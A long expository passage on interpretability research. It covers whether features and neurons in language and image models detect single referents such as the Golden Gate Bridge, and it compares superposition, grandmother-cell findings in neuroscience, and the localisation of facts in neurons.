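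Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that detection may be more informative than this when the labels are good. They used a version of the F1 score to match features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the site's forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out a check based on the output score made only a modest difference. They kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, so their results apply to the best-labelled features, not typical ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not always the best for steering, and recommends adding others whose directions are close to a linear probe's.

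Both of Arad and colleagues' scores depend on individual tokens, which limits their use for a feature that represents a landmark. For example, the ten tokens most directly promoted by the vector for Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none of the ten names the tower or Paris. The feature's output score would measure whether steering promotes tokens like these, yet steering with the feature made Llama write about the Eiffel Tower. The later layers must have turned the vector into the appropriate words, so a test of a middle-layer feature has to examine the text the model goes on to write.

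## Narrow detectors among the model's own neurons

A dictionary can produce a narrow feature by merging broader directions, so it helps to look for narrow units that don't depend on a dictionary. Neurons are the obvious candidates, because the model's own training sets their weights and finding them doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or a sparsity penalty. If a single neuron detects a single person or place, its narrowness is a property of the model.

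### People and characters in CLIP

In 2005, neuroscientists recording from a patient's brain found a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Some neurons in its image network responded to one public figure or fictional character across photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name.

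One neuron in CLIP responded to Donald Trump. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, labelled them by hand, and estimated how likely each kind of image was at each level of activation. The neuron fired strongly on Trump himself, including in caricatures, and more weakly on associates such as Mike Pence. Templeton and colleagues later graded the Golden Gate Bridge feature in much the same way and found a similar pattern, with weak activations on related landmarks. The Trump neuron shows this pattern without an autoencoder, which makes it more plausible that networks themselves respond weakly to things closely associated with a referent, and that the bridge feature's weak activations are not a defect of its autoencoder.

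Another neuron responded to Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. It was not specific to the character, because it also responded to photographs of spiders and to the written word "spider". Spiders are a hard negative for a Spider-Man detector, meaning a closely related input that it should not respond to.

### The evidence against neurons in language models

Neurons in language models seemed much less promising. Bricken and colleagues had a person use a rubric to score neurons from their one-layer model out of 14. As Cammarata notes, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and tested the descriptions by simulation. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

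Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron's activations correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. Randomly chosen features were also more specific than randomly chosen neurons. A Time article about Anthropic's research illustrated how one neuron can respond to unrelated things with a neuron that might fire on semicolons in code, references to burritos and discussion of the Golden Gate Bridge.

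The low correlations show that the dictionary did more than rediscover neurons, but they don't show that the neurons were meaningless. Suppose a feature's activation is the sum of $n$ neurons' activations, which are independent and vary equally. Its correlation with each neuron is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 12 neurons, this is 0.29, so a feature could fall below the 0.3 threshold even if each of the 12 neurons detected something clear, such as suspension bridges or San Francisco. The comparison of specificity is better evidence against neurons because it tests them directly. But it covers only the texts that activate them, not what they add to the model's computation.

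### Why one neuron can act in two directions

Most recent language models use a different kind of neuron from the one in a standard MLP block. It compares the residual stream vector $h$ with two learned patterns and multiplies the results:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\;(\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first pattern works as a gate. If the gate's dot product is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other dot product is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate's dot product is −3 and the other is 2, the activation is only about −0.3.

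The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. A neuron that activates positively only on text about ships and negatively only on text about cheese would be polysemantic by older standards, but would count as two poles that each respond to one topic.

### Neurons for Trump and the Titanic

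In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, often with a few related minor ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

Some of these neurons appear to detect one particular thing. One detects Donald Trump and, much like CLIP's Trump neuron, activates weakly on his supporters' red hats and people connected to him. Another detects the Titanic and activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. An automated tool also attributed seemingly unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron. Many of these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

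However, a neuron with one job can still respond to more than one particular thing. A neuron for all ships would count towards the 90% just as the Titanic neuron does, so we can infer little from the estimate about how many neurons are as narrow as the bridge feature.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by suggesting that, during training, neurons add cases related to the ones they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows about the step in between. Such a mixture is more like a family of meanings than a random collection, but it shows that even an orderly neuron can end up detecting a much broader range of things than it did originally.

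The clearest evidence about narrowness comes from image networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata revisited the model with later architectural improvements, without adding neurons or changing the training data, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. In the small networks, a single neuron might detect many kinds of car, while in the large ones different neurons detected particular cars.

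Larger dictionaries split features in a similar way, but the model being studied stays the same. In the image results, the network itself gained narrower units as it grew. If language models behave similarly, some features could be narrow because a large model had enough neurons to represent a particular referent separately. The image results can't establish this, and they concern visual categories, not individual people or buildings.

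### What remains without the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested whether a model needs its neurons' weak activations. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many small blocks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

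If the average loss were 2, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically assign about 6% less probability to the correct next token. This effect is small given that all the weak activations were removed together, so it is direct evidence that strong activations matter most in the neurons of a large model. The experiment did not remove weak activations of dictionary features, so it doesn't show how much those matter.

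Next, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron when it fires strongly and which later neurons use its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into modes. A neuron that fires on two apparently different subjects could have one mode if the model uses it in the same way for both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, but some were polysemantic.

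One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Its main mode has a single referent, the state, which makes it closely comparable to the bridge feature. But a rare mode is easy to overlook. If 2% of the neuron's strong activations were on tornadoes, a random sample of 20 strong activations would include none of them about two times in three. The neuron's specificity for Colorado would be 98%, but it could still mislead anyone who used it to monitor weather reports. Because Colorado also has tornadoes, checking whether the second mode was really separate would require looking at storms elsewhere and at the neuron's effect on later layers.

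Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The negative examples were random text, so this is a weak test of a narrow label.

Two other tests were more demanding. In one, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This restored 73% of the performance that such a replacement could at most restore. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Success at this shows that a description identifies something that activates the neuron, but other things might activate it too.

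### A neuron that adds "John"

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output in each. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this neuron to show why a description of a neuron's inputs can miss its effect on the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

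Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what neurons contribute. A Jacobian describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to estimate which concepts a vector at an intermediate layer represents for the rest of the model. It accounts for the later layers, which is an advantage over the logit lens, which skips them.

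A neuron always adds or subtracts the same output vector, so each pole pushes in one fixed direction. That direction could still mix unrelated concepts, such as "John" and "burrito". Shone and Dunlap found that two unrelated concepts contributed at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

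The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the lens. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version and explained that some positions had contributed very noisy gradients to the original average. The figure would be too low if the noise hid a second concept, and too high if it produced a spurious one.

The "John" neuron does one thing when judged by its output, but it doesn't detect a single referent, because the program and the evangelist are two referents with the same name. It resembles the feature that fired on words in "Golden Gate" phrases, not the bridge feature. A neuron can therefore be clean in the sense of these studies without identifying any one person or thing.

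### Pushing one neuron at a time

A person can steer a model with a neuron by adding its output vector to the residual stream. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a searchable website, its creators did this with each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, once in each direction, and asked the model "Who are you?". They set the strength relative to the typical size of the stream:

$$h_L \leftarrow h_L \pm \alpha\, r_L\,\frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}$$

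Here $r_L$ is the median length of the stream vector after layer $L$. The value of $\alpha$ started at 1.25 and dropped as low as 0.5 if the answer was incoherent.

In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing neuron 271 in layer 7, for instance, made it answer "I am a smallpox virus." The result resembles Golden Gate Claude, but this experiment required no dictionary. It also covered every neuron, so the website's evidence isn't limited to a few hand-picked successes.

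These pushes were strong. Even the weakest was about half the length of a typical activation, which was Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower. The researchers also tested only one question, and a language model classified the answers without a person checking its labels. When they reran 580 clear personas under different computing conditions, 536 reappeared. Random directions of equal length would be a useful control, because some odd identities might appear whatever the direction.

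Even a reliable effect would not show that neuron 271 detects smallpox, because adding the output vector bypasses the gate, so the model receives the vector whether or not the text would have activated the neuron. Showing that it detects smallpox would also require checking that it fires on text about smallpox and not on text about measles or polio.

### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for neurons that could detect harmful text without any training or labels. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that most activated each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens readout.

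The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had likewise found that dictionary features detected harmful intent less well than a linear probe. The neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods. This was a better result than features achieved in AxBench, although the two studies used different tasks.

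Keyword search does badly on harmful text, which has no standard vocabulary, but "Golden Gate Bridge" is an excellent keyword. A neuron for the bridge would be more useful than a search only if it also fired on allusions, translations and passages that just call it "the bridge", without firing on bridges in general.

### Why the studies disagree

The main figures for and against neurons measure different things:

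| Source | Model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | Could a person explain what activates the neuron? | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI's 2023 project | GPT-2 XL | Could a model predict activations from a description? | About 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Does a pole have one main job? | About 90% do |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Does a description separate activating passages from random ones? | 95% accuracy |
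| Shone and Dunlap | Open models, including Llama 3.1 8B | Does a neuron contribute two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% of cases or fewer |

How specific a neuron appears depends on how much of its activation range one examines. A sparse autoencoder sets most of its features to exactly zero on any token, while a gated neuron almost always has some activation, positive or negative. A test that samples the full range therefore counts against the neuron much weak activity that a sparse autoencoder would have removed from a feature. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. Someone who looks only at those extremes will see far fewer unrelated texts. The ablation result is a good reason to look only there when explaining the model's predictions. The other 94% of activations still matters to someone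 using the neuron as an alarm, unless the alarm has the same threshold.

The tools and models have also changed since 2023. GPT-2 XL has ungated neurons, while a gated neuron can respond strongly only when the text satisfies two patterns, which could make it narrower. The newer models are also larger, and agents can now run experiments on each neuron, whereas earlier methods mostly relied on reading examples. Nobody has rerun the 2023 tests unchanged on the new models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the neurons rather than from the people and tools describing them.

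There is also no agreed way to decide what counts as one concept. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that fires on related idioms in two languages, which could count as detecting one concept or two. When Cammarata's team considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in the sets they examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures. This figure supports a weaker claim than the 90%, because it includes neurons that detect several related concepts.

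The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a Newsroom America article (2026) based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that it detected a V shape common to both. If this is right, the neuron detected a single feature all along. But almost any two things have something in common, so an explanation found afterwards has only weak support until it correctly predicts something new. In this case, the neuron should respond to other V shapes and stop responding to pictures of cats and cars once the V is removed.

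The same article quotes several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. They commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer at least part of Potts's complaint. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with such measurements, because someone can know what most neurons detect without knowing how a model arrives at a particular answer.

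### Sparse, but not few

The number of neurons involved is a large part of that difficulty. inneratom-ai allowed each of 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to be kept on every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is around 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers for a single token.

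By comparison, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in each dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. This comparison favors the dictionaries, because their reconstructions are incomplete. The gap seems to close on individual tasks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and they used this basis to trace which neurons cause a model's answer. Explaining one answer may therefore require few neurons, although matching the full model's predictions on ordinary text requires a great many.

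inneratom-ai also questioned how far the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would generalise. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. Counting it, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In addition, a router that sends only certain kinds of token to an expert will make that expert's neurons look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. That suggests that much of the apparent narrowness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

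In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that descriptions should be tested on text that the model finds unfamiliar, where they might be most useful. Suggested tests include random strings of words, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description should also predict more about the model's behaviour than a person could by reading the prompt. Testing on unfamiliar text is a reasonable demand, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown with BERT that a neuron's apparent subject can change with the dataset.

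### Clean neurons and mixed streams

Evidence that neurons are clean isn't automatically evidence against superposition, or vice versa. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron could be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose a model with two neurons represents bridges by the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and burritos by $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. These directions are perpendicular, and the model doesn't represent more concepts than it has dimensions. But the first neuron registers both concepts at 0.71 of their strength, so someone who looked only at that neuron would see a mixture of unrelated concepts.

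Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress concepts into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more because it has far fewer dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, 442,368 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. As further evidence, breaking a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

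If this is right, researchers could be correct to use dictionaries for the stream and neurons for the MLP blocks. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the stream, so clean neurons elsewhere in Claude 3 Sonnet would not make it an artefact, but researchers could use them to find out how the model builds it. In an open model, one could take a feature for a single landmark, measure how much each earlier neuron adds along its direction, and then switch off the largest contributors. If one neuron supplied most of the feature's activation on that landmark and little on others, then one of the model's own neurons would be a narrow detector. If the activation came from dozens of neurons for bridges, cities and colours, the stream would represent the landmark only as a combination of them.

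## What narrow features show about how concepts are stored

Finding a feature or neuron that responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge isn't enough to determine how the model stores the concept of the bridge. Several theories of storage allow for such a unit, and they differ mostly in their predictions about the rest of the network.

### Five accounts of one city

In the earlier example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City without a unit for the city itself. They would also fit Buffalo, unless the first feature responds more strongly to larger cities. This is one of five ways a model might represent New York City.

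| Account | How the model would represent New York City | What the account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | One unit is active for the city and for nothing else | Switching it off affects this city and no other |
| A pattern over many units | Thousands of units are partly active | Each unit responds to many things, and no single one matters much |
| Superposed directions | The city has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others | One direction detects the city, but neurons look mixed, and concepts that are active together cause small errors |
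| A combination of general features | "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are both active | Removing "in New York state" also affects Buffalo and Albany |
| A point on a curved surface | The city is a position on something like a map | Moving along the surface leads to neighbouring places, while a straight line can leave the surface |

The local and distributed accounts of how concepts are stored overlap, because a direction in the residual stream is both one unit in a dictionary and a pattern over thousands of the stream's coordinates. Whether a concept counts as local or distributed therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

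The combination account shows how little a narrow detector can prove. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", and suppose the model represents New York City simply as $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. An autoencoder could learn the feature

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\big((\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{x} - 1.5\big)$$

For New York City the dot product is 2, so the feature fires at 0.5. Chicago has only $\mathbf{a}$ and Albany only $\mathbf{b}$, so the dot product is 1 for both and the feature is off. The feature detects New York City perfectly, even though the model represents the city using only the two general directions.

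A model that relied on such combinations should confuse some pairs of cities with others. If a single vector had to represent New York City and Boston at once, it would contain "large non-capital city", "in New York state", "capital city" and "in Massachusetts". Albany and Worcester together would produce the same four. A transformer can partly avoid this confusion because each token has its own stream, but a model with a separate direction for every city would avoid it entirely.

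If concepts are stored as curved shapes, narrow features may be pieces of a larger shape, like arcs of a circle. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The dictionary rebuilt this curve from 23 features, whose labels include words beginning with "Hor" and words beginning with "morph". None of the labels refers to rhyme, so each could be accurate without describing what the features have in common.

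Goodfire also tested the prediction about straight lines in a small model trained on pictures of a car on a hill. Moving the model's activation along the curve for the car's position made the car move smoothly in the predicted image. Moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image or made the car jump to a different place.

### The precedent of the grandmother cell

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about the same question of how concepts are stored. In the 1960s, Jerry Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to one familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and Jerzy Konorski independently proposed similar "gnostic" cells. At the opposite extreme is a code in which each cell responds to many pictures with similar basic features, and very many cells must be active together to recognise anyone.

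*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings that at first seemed to support the grandmother cell. The researchers recorded from 993 units through electrodes that doctors had implanted in eight epilepsy patients. Each unit was a single neuron or a small group that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. The researchers classed 51 of the 132 as responding consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object.

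The best-known unit fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and weakly or not at all for 80 other pictures. The Halle Berry neuron mentioned earlier passed a harder test, firing for pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show her.

Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had identified both buildings as the opera house, so the unit's activity matched what the patient thought the pictures showed. A feature's apparent false positives could have the same explanation. If the bridge feature fired on a photograph of a similar red bridge, the model might have misidentified that bridge as the one the feature detects.

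### Why a cell found with few pictures probably responds to others

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The sessions also lasted only about half an hour, so patients saw a tiny fraction of the things they would recognise. If each cell responded to only one thing, as a grandmother cell would, the researchers would have been very lucky to find any of these cells so quickly.

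A calculation with invented numbers shows how lucky the researchers would have had to be. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things, each cell responds to exactly one of them, and a session includes 100. Any given cell then has a 1% chance of responding to something in the session. The electrodes recorded about 47 units per session, so the researchers should have found about one responsive unit in every two sessions. They found about six per session. The comparison favours their argument, because they chose the pictures for these sessions partly from ones that had already produced responses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

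According to Discover (2009), the researchers later estimated that about 0.1% of the neurons in this part of the brain, or roughly a million, respond to any given image, and that each neuron responds to a few dozen things. The two estimates are connected. If 0.1% of cells respond to each of 30,000 things, the average cell must respond to

$$0.001 \times 30{,}000 = 30 \text{ things}$$

Such a cell would usually look like a grandmother cell. Suppose that a session shows 100 of the 30,000 things, and the cell responds to one of them. If its other 29 things are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is among the remaining 99 pictures is about

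$$\left(1 - \frac{29}{29{,}999}\right)^{99} \approx 0.91$$

In about nine sessions out of ten, then, a cell that responds to 30 things would appear to respond to only one.

The other things a neuron or feature responds to are often related to the one already found. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) notes that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a neuron that responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding. The bridge feature's weak response to other San Francisco landmarks is similar, so testing related things is a good way to find responses that a first test missed.

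*The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) describes how popular accounts revived the idea of the grandmother cell after 2005, although Quian Quiroga did not accept the name for these neurons. Recordings of larger populations have since shown that the choice between the two extremes was misleading. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units while 25 patients looked at 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the pattern of activity across units could identify the category of images they had not been trained on. The same region therefore contains both highly selective cells and a population pattern that carries more general information, so finding such cells is not evidence against such a pattern.

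### The same argument applied to features

Part of this reasoning also applies to dictionaries. Suppose text could mention 100,000 different things, and the bridge feature responds strongly to 50 of them besides the bridge. A researcher who tested the feature on 100 of the 100,000 things, chosen at random, would get no false alarms about 95% of the time ($(1 - 0.0005)^{100} \approx 0.95$). Finding no false alarms in 100 prompts therefore doesn't rule out that the feature responds to dozens of other subjects.

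Researchers can test specificity much more thoroughly in a model than in a patient, because they can run the model on millions of tokens and sample from everything that activates the feature. If 1,000 randomly chosen strong activations all concerned the bridge, other subjects would probably account for less than 0.3% of all strong activations. But that share depends on how often the other subjects appear in the text. The feature could respond just as strongly to an obscure bridge in Portugal, and the sample might never include it.

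Electrodes pick up only a few dozen cells out of many millions, so finding a highly selective one suggests that many cells respond to each thing. Finding a narrow feature in a language model does not suggest that many features represent the same thing. A search with the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" checks every feature in the dictionary at once, so it would find a feature for the bridge even if there were only one.

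### How many directions fit

Superposition requires far more directions than dimensions, and a short calculation gives a sense of how many could coexist. The figures are only illustrative. They assume random directions, and Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $D$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of

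$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}$$

In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but a standard bound shows that one can choose about $e^{D\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions without any two having a similarity above $\varepsilon$. That gives about 28,000 directions for a limit of 0.1 and about 10 billion for a limit of 0.15.

Storing directions is therefore easy, but reading them becomes harder when many are active at once. Suppose that $k$ features are active at strength 1 and the model checks for another feature by taking a dot product with its direction. Each active feature adds a small error. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their total has a typical size of

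$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{D}} = \sqrt{\frac{300}{8{,}192}} \approx 0.19$$

for 300 active features in 8,192 dimensions. That is 19% of the strength of one feature.

An error of this size seems tolerable for one feature but not for a dictionary of millions. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.45% of inactive features would appear active at more than half strength. Among 12 million features, that is about 54,000 false alarms, compared with 300 really active features.

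The problem nearly disappears if most of the active features are weak, because the error depends on the squares of their strengths. With 30 features at full strength and 270 at a tenth of it, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30 + 270 \times 0.01}{8{,}192}} \approx 0.063$$

Half strength is then about eight times the typical error, and practically none of the 12 million features would reach it by chance. So the number of concepts a model can hold in superposition depends mainly on how many are strongly active together. Real feature directions aren't random, though. The features for the bridge and Alcatraz point in similar directions, so interference between them should be larger than these averages suggest.

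*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. Multiplying out the model's weights gives the direct effect of each input token on each possible next token. The token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", most strongly promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training text. This connection can only make predictions worse, so there would be no reason for it to be large if the model could set each connection separately.

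Such connections do little harm, because other parts of the model usually outweigh them. When the researchers removed the 70% of connections that had the least effect on the output, including connections to and from learned features, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats. This is good evidence that a crowded stream produces spurious connections, but it comes from a tiny model and doesn't address Cammarata's objection that superposition is the wrong explanation for mixed neurons.

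### Detecting a concept, representing it and storing facts about it

People who say that a model "has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" may be making any of three claims, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | How to test it | Evidence for the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects the bridge | Compare its activations with what the text is about | Good at high activations |
| The feature represents the bridge in later computation | Change its value and see whether answers about this bridge change | Steering at ten times its maximum, but no reported ablation |
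| The feature stores facts about the bridge | Change the weights involved and see whether the model forgets, for example, when the bridge opened | None |

Where a feature fires can show whether it detects a concept or represents it. The California feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the Kobe Bryant example fires most strongly on text that follows a mention of California, and less strongly on the word itself. A pure detector of the name would fire more strongly on the name than on the text after it. This feature seems to represent the state as context for later text.

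Golden Gate Claude brought up the toll and the fog when only one feature had changed, but this doesn't establish the third claim. The feature only adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, and the later layers could respond to that vector by retrieving facts such as the toll, just as they would if the user had named the bridge. An SAE feature can't store anything for the model, because the model runs without the autoencoder, so any claim about storage has to be about the model's own weights.

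### The search for facts in neurons

That search began in the MLP blocks. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described them as key-value memories, in which a neuron's input weights match a pattern in the text, sometimes quite a shallow one, and its output weights then promote particular next words.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues went further and argued that a fact could be localised to between two and five "knowledge neurons". To find them, they gave a model a sentence with the answer missing and gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $a_i$. A neuron's score is its total effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer along the way:

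$$\text{score}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

By changing the activations of the neurons with the highest scores, they could change the model's answer without any further training.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in the same year. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and then ran it again with noise added to the tokens that name the tower, so that it could no longer answer correctly. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state from the clean run. The effect of a state is

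$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy, state restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy})$$

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" measures a state's effect by how much restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer. If restoring one state raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 35%, that state's effect is 33 percentage points. The paper concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. To support this, it describes an edit to the weights of one such block that made the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

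The edit was narrower than a change of belief. *But is it really in Rome* reports that it works only if the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt approached the same fact from the other direction, without naming the tower, the model talked about the Colosseum, as if it had not been edited. The edit changed what the model produces after a particular name and left the rest of its knowledge about Rome and Paris as it was.

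Edits can also be too broad. An edit that changes a model's answer for the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles may also make it name Los Angeles as the previous host. If the edited weights stored only the fact about the next host, the answer about the previous host would not change.

The connection between tracing and editing was also weaker than it had seemed. When researchers traced 652 facts in the open model GPT-J, many of the strongest effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the successful editing methods change layers 4 to 9. An edit can therefore work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

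*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) describes the reasoning that such studies share. Researchers use a heuristic to choose a candidate location, edit the model's representations there, and treat the expected change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located there. This last step is weak because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can overwrite an answer supplied by weights in another. Similarly, steering Claude with the bridge feature shows that the feature's direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model stores its knowledge of the bridge there.

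A model that knows more facts than it has neurons also cannot have a separate neuron for each fact. If each fact depends on at least one neuron, some neurons must be used for more than one fact.

### Many neurons, each of them readable

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which contradicts the idea that a handful of knowledge neurons store it. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several interpretable paths. The "John" neuron in the previous section is part of two such recalls.

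Several paths to the same answer would explain why removing a single neuron often has little effect. Suppose three paths each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 3. The right answer still wins 4 to 3 without one path, but loses 3 to 2 without two. A researcher who removed each path separately would find that none of them was necessary, although all three contribute.

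Arora and colleagues had reached a compatible result for multi-step questions. On questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried out individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and steering these sets changed the answer. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

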